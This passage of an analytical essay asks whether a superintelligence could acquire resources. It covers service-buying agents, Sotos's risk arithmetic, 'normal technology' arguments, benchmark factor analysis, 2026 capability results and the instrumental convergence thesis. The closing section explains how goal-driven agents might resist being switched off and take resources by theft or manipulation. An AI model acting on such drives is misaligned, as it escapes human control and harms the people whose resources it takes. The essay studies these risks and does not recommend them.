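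It is debatable whether an agent and the services it hires would count as one superintelligence. Bostrom excludes companies because they are too loosely integrated. An agent that consults a hundred services within a second is more tightly integrated than any company, and is perhaps more like a person using a calculator. Whether the agent and its services count as one superintelligence makes little difference to the claim about resources.

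The part of Drexler's case that still holds concerns competition. An agent of this kind would arrive in a world where governments, firms and other agents could buy the same services, so their plans would be superhuman too. Sellers could also refuse its business or report it. These are good reasons to doubt that it would take over the world, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could gather resources, since many companies grow rich and diversify even though their rivals have equally good lawyers and accountants. Coordinating so many parts would be a further problem.

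### An intellect and its means of action

Even if a broad intellect exists, as one machine or as a buyer of services, it still needs some means of acting. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, distinguishes a "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" through which it changes the world, such as weapons, machines, networks and words. A superintelligence without any peripheral systems would harm nobody, however brilliant or malevolent it was. Sotos compares it to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but can barely communicate or move.

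Sotos concludes that the danger lies in the peripheral systems. An asteroid could wipe out humanity without any intelligence. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus let him kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, and Sotos remarks that Stalin could not have done it in Switzerland with the same brain. Sotos also thinks that a human assisted by a narrow system can already pose nearly every threat that people fear from a superintelligence, or will do so before a superintelligence does. The one exception in his chart of threats to civilisation is "new inventions", which would need a superintelligence.

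Part of this is plainly right, and it supplies the step between abilities and resources that the 2016 sentence leaves out. Sotos usefully adds that carrying out a plan takes time. A machine might become superintelligent within minutes and immediately form a perfect plan, but the plan might require a radio transmitter every thousand feet across the world. Nobody could install those overnight, however clever the design, and people could interfere in the meantime.

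The weakness is that Sotos tends to treat the peripheral systems as given. Stalin got control of his security apparatus through years of political manoeuvring, which is something a central system does. Sotos also counts words as a peripheral system, citing Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped to bring about the American Revolution. So any machine that can hold a conversation already has at least one means of action. People use words to get jobs, loans, votes and passwords, and use those to get most other means.

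Switzerland is then the more instructive case in Sotos's comparison, because it suggests that the outcome depends on how easily someone can seize the systems that run a state or an economy. Sotos recommends making that harder. He contrasts American nuclear weapons, which engineers have worked for decades to protect against unauthorised use, with the systems that move food, water and energy, many of which are connected to the internet without comparable safeguards.

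### Testing Sotos's arithmetic

Sotos also tries to calculate how much difference a superintelligence would make. He supposes that *N* independent actors could each end civilisation, and that each has the same probability *P* of doing so in any year. Civilisation survives one year if none of them does it, which has probability (1 − *P*) to the power *N*, and it survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*) to the power *Ny*. Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time. When *P* is small, it is very nearly

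median survival in years = 0.693 / (*N* × *P*).

With 3,000 actors, each with a yearly probability of one in a million, the denominator is 0.003 and the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as each of the others brings the number of actors to 3,001 and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 actors, the median would be 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of actors, so adding one makes little difference when there are already many.

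The newcomer may not be exactly as dangerous as the others, so Sotos counts an actor with *k* times the usual probability as *k* ordinary actors. Adding a superintelligence a hundred times as dangerous as a person would be like adding a hundred people, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". He counts one with a 5% chance each year as 50,000 people. Sotos doesn't state the median for this case, but his formulas give a median of about 13 years.

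| Yearly chance that the new actor ends civilisation | Ordinary actors it counts as | Median survival | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 231 years | 28 days |
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 224 years | 7 years |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 115 years | 116 years |
| 5% | 50,000 | 13 years | 218 years |

The result depends almost entirely on how the newcomer's probability compares with everyone else's combined 0.3% a year in this example. A newcomer below that figure raises the total modestly, while one well above it accounts for most of the total. Someone who already thinks a superintelligence would be like one more dangerous person will therefore conclude that it is unimportant, and someone who agrees with MIRI will conclude that it is the main danger. The arithmetic is correct, but the two sides disagree about the probability that goes into it.

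The 5% figure doesn't settle the matter either. It comes from a 2008 survey in which researchers on existential risk gave a 5% chance of a superintelligence killing a billion people before 2100. Spread evenly over 92 years, that is about 0.056% a year, and the median would be about 195 years. Sotos used a much higher number to be generous to the other side. But the survey figure also covers the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence this century, so the yearly danger from one that exists would have to be higher than the even spread suggests.

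One of Sotos's two replies to the worry about a very dangerous newcomer is that if humans were already 99% likely to end civilisation within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. That is true, but in his own example of 3,000 people, the chance over 20 years is only about 6%. Adding an actor with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year raises it to about 66%.

His other reply is that a world with 50,000 dangerous people is closer and more likely than one with murderous software. Even if he is right, the software would still add to the danger when it arrived. With 50,000 such people, the median time is about 14 years, and adding the 5% actor cuts it to about 7.

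The model also assumes that the actors are independent. A superintelligence that recruited helpers, sold them plans or started a war between states would change the other actors' probabilities as well as adding its own, and the formula has no term for that. The model is also a limited guide to gathering resources, because ending civilisation takes one success by anybody, whereas an actor who wants to own and control things has to obtain them and keep them from others.

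### Slow institutions and slow experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society limits AI's power more than hardware does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is trivial. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps that happen at different speeds.

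Factories got the full benefit of electricity only after their owners reorganised the work. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give radiology as a more recent example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because machines would overtake them within five years. The profession is now expected to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists have some identified skill that AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

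Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, apply the same reasoning to machines that improve themselves. Many limits on an AI system come from laws, organisations and habits, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, and a cleverer computer would not by itself change that. In a note, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

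Their evidence is mostly about people being slow to use AI, which limits access to some resources much more than others. A hospital or ministry may take years to let a machine make decisions, and until then the machine lacks that authority. But an agent with an account and some money can rent computers or hire a freelancer the same day, without waiting for slower institutions to adopt AI. Slow adoption also limits the pace of change more than its final extent. Factories did eventually electrify, and the 2016 claim sets no deadline.

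Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on AI *should* be external. That is sensible advice, but part of their prediction depends on people taking it. They say that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction.

They also hold that human ability comes from tools and knowledge more than from biology, and they count AI as another tool. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction bears directly on Bostrom's list of superpowers. They think computation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, because much of what decides an election is unpredictable for everybody.

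The writer Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point, because they meant people with modern tools, not brains alone. This answer works only while the people contribute something. If a person just signs an AI's forecast, the team will match the AI only because the AI did the forecasting. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

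The physical world also slows progress. Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider to test their ideas. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and someone then has to check whether the omission mattered. Narayanan similarly distinguishes tasks where humans lack computing power, such as chess, from tasks where they lack knowledge, such as medical research.

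Events in 2026 fit this distinction fairly well. Machines overtook people first in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, while the experimentalists Lin mentions are less impressed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that even small intellectual advantages can have large practical effects and compound quickly. But a mind with such advantages would still have to wait for physical processes, such as concrete setting when it builds a factory.

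Thinkism is therefore a strong objection to instant new technology, but a much weaker one to gathering resources that already exist. A superintelligence could get money, rented computers and human cooperation without discovering anything about subatomic particles, as long as somebody was willing to provide them.

Drexler's picture makes this easier. A service that books freight, designs parts or hires staff on request is a peripheral system in Sotos's sense, and any customer can connect to it. As such services multiply, a machine would have to invent or seize fewer means of action, and more would depend on who was willing to sell to it.

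## Whether AI ability rises across domains together

Kelly expects AI to split into many kinds of mind with different strengths, while Bostrom expects a system that is good at AI research to acquire other abilities as well. If Kelly is right, a model's test score in mathematics should be a poor guide to its score in law or programming. If abilities rise together, the best model in one subject should usually be at or near the top in the others. Researchers have checked for these patterns with a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

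### How factor analysis works

The method starts from a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each test. Any two columns have a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, near 0 if the scores are unrelated, and negative if the models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different tests nearly always correlate positively. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, *g* or general intelligence, contributes to all the scores.

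Factor analysis asks how well a few hidden quantities, called factors, can reproduce all the correlations in the table. With one factor, each score has two parts:

score = loading × *g* + remainder.

Here *g* varies by AI model, and a test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. The remainder is what is specific to that model on that test. If all the scores are on the same standard scale, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. When mathematics and physics tests correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, they share something besides *g*, and the analyst needs another factor.

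Researchers usually report a factor's share of the variance, which is how much of the difference between models it accounts for. Principal component analysis, a related method, divides up all the variation in the scores, while factor analysis divides up only the variation the tests have in common, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable. In humans, the first principal component typically accounts for 40–60% of all the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

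A factor summarises a table of scores and may not correspond to anything inside the AI systems. For example, vocabulary and running speed rise together among children aged five to fifteen because older children do better at both, not because a single talent produces both.

### One large factor and a small remainder

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The firm gives every model the same tests under the same conditions. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning-effort setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments or command-line tasks. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores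 on all twelve benchmarks.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. A standard check that compares the data with random numbers supported only one factor. The paid-work benchmarks did not form a separate group, and models that did well on exams mostly did well on the simulated jobs too.

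Some of this resembles the children's vocabulary and running speed. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' scores on the first factor, because newer models tend to be better at everything. After Zhu subtracted from each score the part that release date predicted, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. A large general factor remained, even though the subtraction also removes real progress, since developers learn to build better models.

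Zhu then hid one paid-work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors together accounted for 81%. The first factor alone accounted for only 11%, probably because the procedure spreads general ability over all three. The gain from using several factors was small but statistically solid, and it also appeared for most of the academic benchmarks. It reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well. One number therefore captures most of the differences between current models, with a modest remainder due to their particular strengths.

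The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu's survey of earlier work includes a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors among 29 models and a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight among 60.

Larger samples also show strong correlations. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,272 models answering multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects, from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.916. But only about 2% of the models came from the official accounts of major developers. Hobbyists and small teams made the rest, mostly by adapting a few base models, so the sample contains far fewer independent models than its size suggests. Every question also had the same four-option format, so skill at that format would raise a model's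 score in all 56 subjects.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a similar collection of more than 4,000 models to compare six possible structures, including a single factor and a set of unrelated factors. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers slightly better than the other structures did. They also found exceptions to the rule that larger models do better, since performance could improve with size on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

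### Whether reasoning models broke the pattern

In September 2024, developers began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer argues that the general factor weakened when these models arrived. The evidence comes from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First component's share of all variation |
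|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

This would matter a good deal if it were right, because it would mean AI was becoming less general as it became more capable. But four models are too few to show it, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models and four tests, random scores would give the first component about 60% on average, so a figure of 64% can't distinguish a weakened general factor from a sample too small to reveal one. By then the best models were also getting close to full marks on some of these tests, which left little difference between them for any factor to explain. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component never fell below 90%.

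Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from a set of five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of the arithmetic. Because the five tests had almost equal loadings, removing the component was much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not the models specialise.

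Scores on competition mathematics still correlated positively with scores on graduate-level science questions, as did scores on school arithmetic with scores on programming. This suggests that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills, although the analysis covered only 19 models.

### A single capability scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives each model one overall score. Whereas Zhu tested for a general factor, Epoch's method assumes one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed it because new models rarely take old tests and old models never take new ones. Their 179 models and 38 benchmarks could have produced 6,802 scores, and only 1,324 of these existed. To fill the gaps they supposed that

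expected score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* controls how steeply scores rise. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Their estimates were 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.60 for GPT-4, so on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an *α* of 3, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 about 4%. A computer searches for the values that come closest to all the known scores at once.

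Ho and colleagues assumed a single number for simplicity, and they say the assumption is "of course not the case". The formula still works fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. This pattern is weak evidence that the companies concentrate on different things.

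The current version of the index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Both anchors are AI models, so a score of 166 does not show whether a model is better or worse than a human expert at anything.

Epoch also calculates separate scores for some domains. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall but reached 167 in software engineering. These gaps are small next to the 20 points between the two anchor models, which came out about a year apart.

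Which model ranks first depends on who chooses the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on the firm's own index. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Astra joint first with Claude Opus 5.5, while Fable 5.1 tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise, but all of these models are far ahead of GPT-4 on any sensible choice of tests.

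### Why the scores might move together

A single underlying ability could explain the correlations. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* raises another possibility, that companies work hard to improve each release in many domains but do the work separately for each domain. Models from a company with more money and staff would then be better at everything. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer notes, which could raise many scores at once.

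The two explanations make different predictions about skills that no company is working on. A shared ability should improve those skills too, whereas separate efforts would leave them unchanged. Leaderboards can't settle the question, because companies have a reason to work on any skill that appears on one. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes a broader study of thousands of real-world tasks, in which AI improved quickly but mostly smoothly, like a "rising tide", with few sudden jumps from failure to success. That pattern doesn't settle the question either, because it is compatible with both explanations.

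Which explanation is correct may not matter much for gathering resources. Companies work on the skills that customers pay for, and many of those skills are useful for getting money, contracts and computing power. Separate efforts would therefore still produce a system with a wide range of profitable skills, but they would be less likely to produce the superiority in virtually every domain that Bostrom's definition requires.

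### Rising together and being superior

None of these percentages compares a model with a person. A general factor shows that models good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it doesn't show that any model beats humans in even one domain.

Suppose three successive models score 40, 70 and 98 in mathematics, and 5, 8 and 11 in repairing boilers. A trained fitter scores 90 in repairing boilers. The models' two sets of scores correlate almost perfectly, and one factor accounts for almost all the variation, yet the best model is still far worse than the fitter at repairing boilers. Correlations don't measure how high the scores are or how fast each one is rising, and a claim of superiority depends on both.

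For the same reason, uneven abilities do not by themselves rule out superintelligence. A model might outperform people in every domain, but by very different margins. Knowing whether it does requires measuring each ability against human performance.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way of doing this. They work at Google DeepMind, and their measure takes human beings as the baseline. For each task they calculate a *z*-score:

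*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, so a *z*-score of 2 puts a model two standard deviations above the average person. To keep one very large lead from dominating the result, they suggest capping *z*-scores, for example at 3 and −3. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the model's *z*-scores across all the tasks. It is zero if the model's lead or deficit is the same on every task.

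The paper's worked example compares two Gemini models on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which puts it 1.02 standard deviations below.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
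|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the *z*-scores. The newer model was better at both tasks, and its index was lower because its puzzle score had improved more. Morris and colleagues present this to illustrate the method, and two tasks can't establish that AI in general is becoming less jagged.

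The choice of tests also pushes the index down. The mathematics competition has 15 questions, so even a perfect paper gives a *z*-score of only 2.50, which Gemini 3 Pro had nearly reached. Almost any further progress had to come from the puzzles, which would narrow the gap. A model with full marks on both tests would score 0.47 on the index, however much its real abilities in the two fields differed. The mathematics baseline also describes experts, while the puzzle baseline describes people in general.

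The index measures spread, so a low score does not show great breadth. A system would score zero if it were far above humans by the same margin at everything, or equally far below them. With the cap at 3, any system more than three standard deviations above people on every task also scores zero, even if its leads vary enormously. Conversely, a system one standard deviation above the human average on half of its tasks and three above on the other half would have an index of 1, making it more jagged than Gemini 3 Pro even though it never falls below the human average. For Bostrom's definition, the lowest *z*-score is more useful than the spread, preferably with experts as the baseline.

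### Strongest and weakest domains in late 2026

In late 2026, the best AI systems ranged from far beyond most experts in some domains to well short of a competent freelancer in others. The figures for mathematics, hacking and operating a computer come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). For medicine, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes how the company's system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

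Three further tests use tasks that resemble whole pieces of work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, including graphic design and planning research. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven lucrative fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology.

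| Domain | Best result | Human comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems | 98% | None given | OpenAI |
| Exploiting security flaws | 100% | None given | OpenAI |
| Diagnosing very hard cases | 83% | Physicians with reference materials: 36% | Microsoft AI |
| Operating a computer | 72.6% | None given | OpenAI |
| Programming as an agent | 70 on an index | None given | Artificial Analysis |
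| Office tasks at Epoch | 65% on average | Epoch's standard for its own staff | Hong and colleagues |
| Freelance projects | 15.8% | The professional's own work sets the pass mark | Center for AI Safety |
| Eleven lucrative fields | 12% | None given | Kan and colleagues |

The rows use different scales. The freelance test counts a project only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, so a project that is nine-tenths right counts as a failure. Epoch's figure is the average share of marks on a detailed scoring guide, so a model can score well without producing anything usable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November, and none of them met Epoch's standard for employees.

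Machines have proved theorems that no one had been able to prove, so the case for their superiority in mathematics no longer depends on benchmarks. The medical result is also striking, but it compared the system with generalist physicians on difficult cases from a medical journal. The system kept a clear lead on more ordinary emergency cases, at 80% to 47%. The relevant test for superintelligence would be harder, because it would compare the system with the best specialist for each disease.

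The freelance figure is the lowest of those that compare AI directly with humans, and it is rising quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Less than a year later, the best agent completed 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240. That agent used Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic has since released stronger versions, so the figure probably understates what AI could do by December 2026.

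The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They often failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An AI agent acting as a judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. Agents were also poor at telling good work from bad, which would handicap any system that bought services from others.

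Results also depend on the software around a model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a test of abstract puzzles through the organisers' standard interface and 99.9% through a different one. A model may therefore score low because of a poor setup, or score high only with a setup that few users have.

Robotics has no row in the table because none of these tests requires a machine to move anything. The benchmarks behind the general-factor studies don't either. Their correlations are among tasks that a person could do at a desk, so they don't show whether the model that is best at mathematics would also be best at laying bricks. *The Shape of AI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, lists action in the physical world among the obstacles that companies might tackle next. Until they do, a system with money could hire people for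 physical work.

OpenAI nevertheless said at Astra's launch that the model probably marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is weaker than superintelligence because it covers only "most" such work and doesn't require a large margin. Even so, the results for office and freelance work cast some doubt on the claim, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks.

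### Whether the weak spots will last

*The Shape of AI* attributes to the writer Tomas Pueyo the view that these gaps will stop mattering. On this view, human ability stays roughly where it is while AI ability grows, so AI's weakest skills may eventually pass the human level too, even if they remain weak compared with its other skills. The paper questions this because models do not permanently learn from new experience as people do. Without such memory, they might stay below people at many tasks while far surpassing them at others.

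A small gap can also hold up a large job. The essay describes a system built on GPT-4.1 that reproduced and updated twelve medical reviews in two days, work that would have taken people about twelve years. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person still had to do part of the work. The system lacked a means of action, which an email account would have supplied. Other gaps, such as memory, may need new research.

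One Useful Thing uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a weak point that holds back a whole system. Companies focus on these weak points, and when they fix one, everything that depended on it can improve at once. For example, better image generation suddenly made AI much better at producing slides. AI might therefore become capable in more domains in sudden jumps, even if the underlying abilities rise smoothly. Each jump so far has also exposed new tasks that need people.

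Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. A benchmark on which models already score 98% can't show how much better the next model is.

### Forecasts of superiority at nearly everything

Forecasters disagree about when, or whether, the remaining gaps will close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. Its members gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As MIT FutureTech noted in April, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that soon after 2027 AI could be better than nearly everyone at nearly every task.

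The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts cover slightly different events, because taking over all the work people do also requires machines, permission and customers, while beating experts at a task does not. Even allowing for that, Erdil gave a lower chance than the AI Futures Project did, although Erdil's forecast allowed one more year.

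The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This is good evidence about AI research, which is largely programming and mathematics, where models are strongest. The forecast of "virtually all tasks" holds only if the gains also carry over to fields where practice is slow and success is hard to check. The general-factor studies give some support for this among desk tasks, but none for physical work.

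## Whether agents with almost any goal would seek resources

A system could outperform experts at nearly everything without trying to acquire resources. The main reason to expect that it would try is the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which resources would be useful for almost any final goal. The thesis began as an informal argument about chess-playing robots. Philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to find out how much of it they can prove.

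### From a chess robot to a general thesis

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its game, so it has a reason to get some, and nothing in its goal rules out stealing it. Omohundro compares the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". To behave this way, the robot needs only a goal and a good understanding of what would help achieve it, not greed or ambition.

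Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument on his website, predicts that systems will want to take what others own by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", and will find new ways to use existing resources, such as fusion energy.

All this assumes that an advanced system would act like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Omohundro argues that it would, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and other people can make money out of them. He thinks a system able to redesign itself would remove such flaws and end up maximising expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their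 probabilities. Bostrom is less sure that agents would remove them, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. The mathematical versions of the thesis also assume a perfectly rational agent.

The exact form of the goal matters too. If the robot's goal is to maximise a number in its memory that records its wins, it can increase the number directly without playing. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* predicts that the activity will end, and this would be one way for that to happen. But even this robot would still have reason to secure electricity and stop people from wiping its memory.

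In 2012 Bostrom dropped the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that nobody has an urge to fill in a tax return, although doing so avoids trouble that would get in the way of many other goals. He claims that having certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed at many different goals in many situations, and infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. The five he lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and resources.

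People often accumulate wealth for status, friends or a mate. Bostrom thinks a machine without these social motives could still have reason to gather resources after it had enough computers to run its own mind. Extra resources could let it run faster and for longer, or provide backups and defences. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to guard the planet or to calculate better uses for it. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, as long as it had nothing better to do. *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that an AI with no interest in the physical world would still find matter and energy useful for building and cooling computers.

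Bostrom's most dramatic examples depend on expansion being easy. He imagines a superintelligence without rivals that builds one probe able to travel to other stars and copy itself, after which gathering more resources takes almost no effort. An agent without such technology may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, and an agent that arrives late may find that others already own everything within reach. Bostrom also says that nobody fully understands how the reasoning changes when several superintelligences must take account of one another.

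### An agent that acts in many regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. The agent has a pool of resources and decides at every step how much to send to each region. What it sends determines what it can do there. Its actions change the region and may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its score is

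total utility = utility of region 1 + utility of region 2 + … + utility of region *n*.

The agent always finds the plan with the highest total score. It may be indifferent to some regions, meaning their state doesn't affect its score. Its only reason to act in those regions is to get resources it can use elsewhere.

The proofs rely on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that gives back everything it uses and produces something new. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually return the energy that went into making them. If a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent doesn't care about, and it doesn't interfere with the agent's plans elsewhere, then at least one of the best plans includes gathering resources there. If the proceeds would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no extra resources, then *every* best plan includes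 gathering them.

A further theorem covers an agent that cares only slightly about a region. Suppose that taking the region's resources ruins it, uses up 2 units and yields 5, and that each spare unit adds one point of utility elsewhere. The net gain is then 3 points. An agent indifferent to the region takes the resources, and so does one that values the intact region at 1 point, because it still comes out 2 points ahead. Only an agent that values the intact region at more than 3 points leaves it alone, so mild concern doesn't protect the region. But if the inhabitants can make taking the resources use up 6 units instead of 2, even an indifferent agent will stay away.

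An agent may also value a region in a way that doesn't help anyone living there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe made of 0s and 1s in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a digit to get one unit of energy, which permanently scrambles that digit, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. If the whole universe is a single region with four 0s, and the agent cares only about that region, it burns two of the 0s and uses the energy to change the other two into 1s, so none of the original digits survives.

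Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who think a powerful AI would be harmless. The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that such a system would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere would not protect Earth, since the agent can take resources from both the asteroids and Earth. Earth would be safe only if exploiting it took more resources than it yielded, but every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. The model makes this reply too easy, because its agent can act in every region at every step with unlimited attention. A real system's attention might be limited, and it might gain more by using that attention elsewhere than by fighting over Earth.

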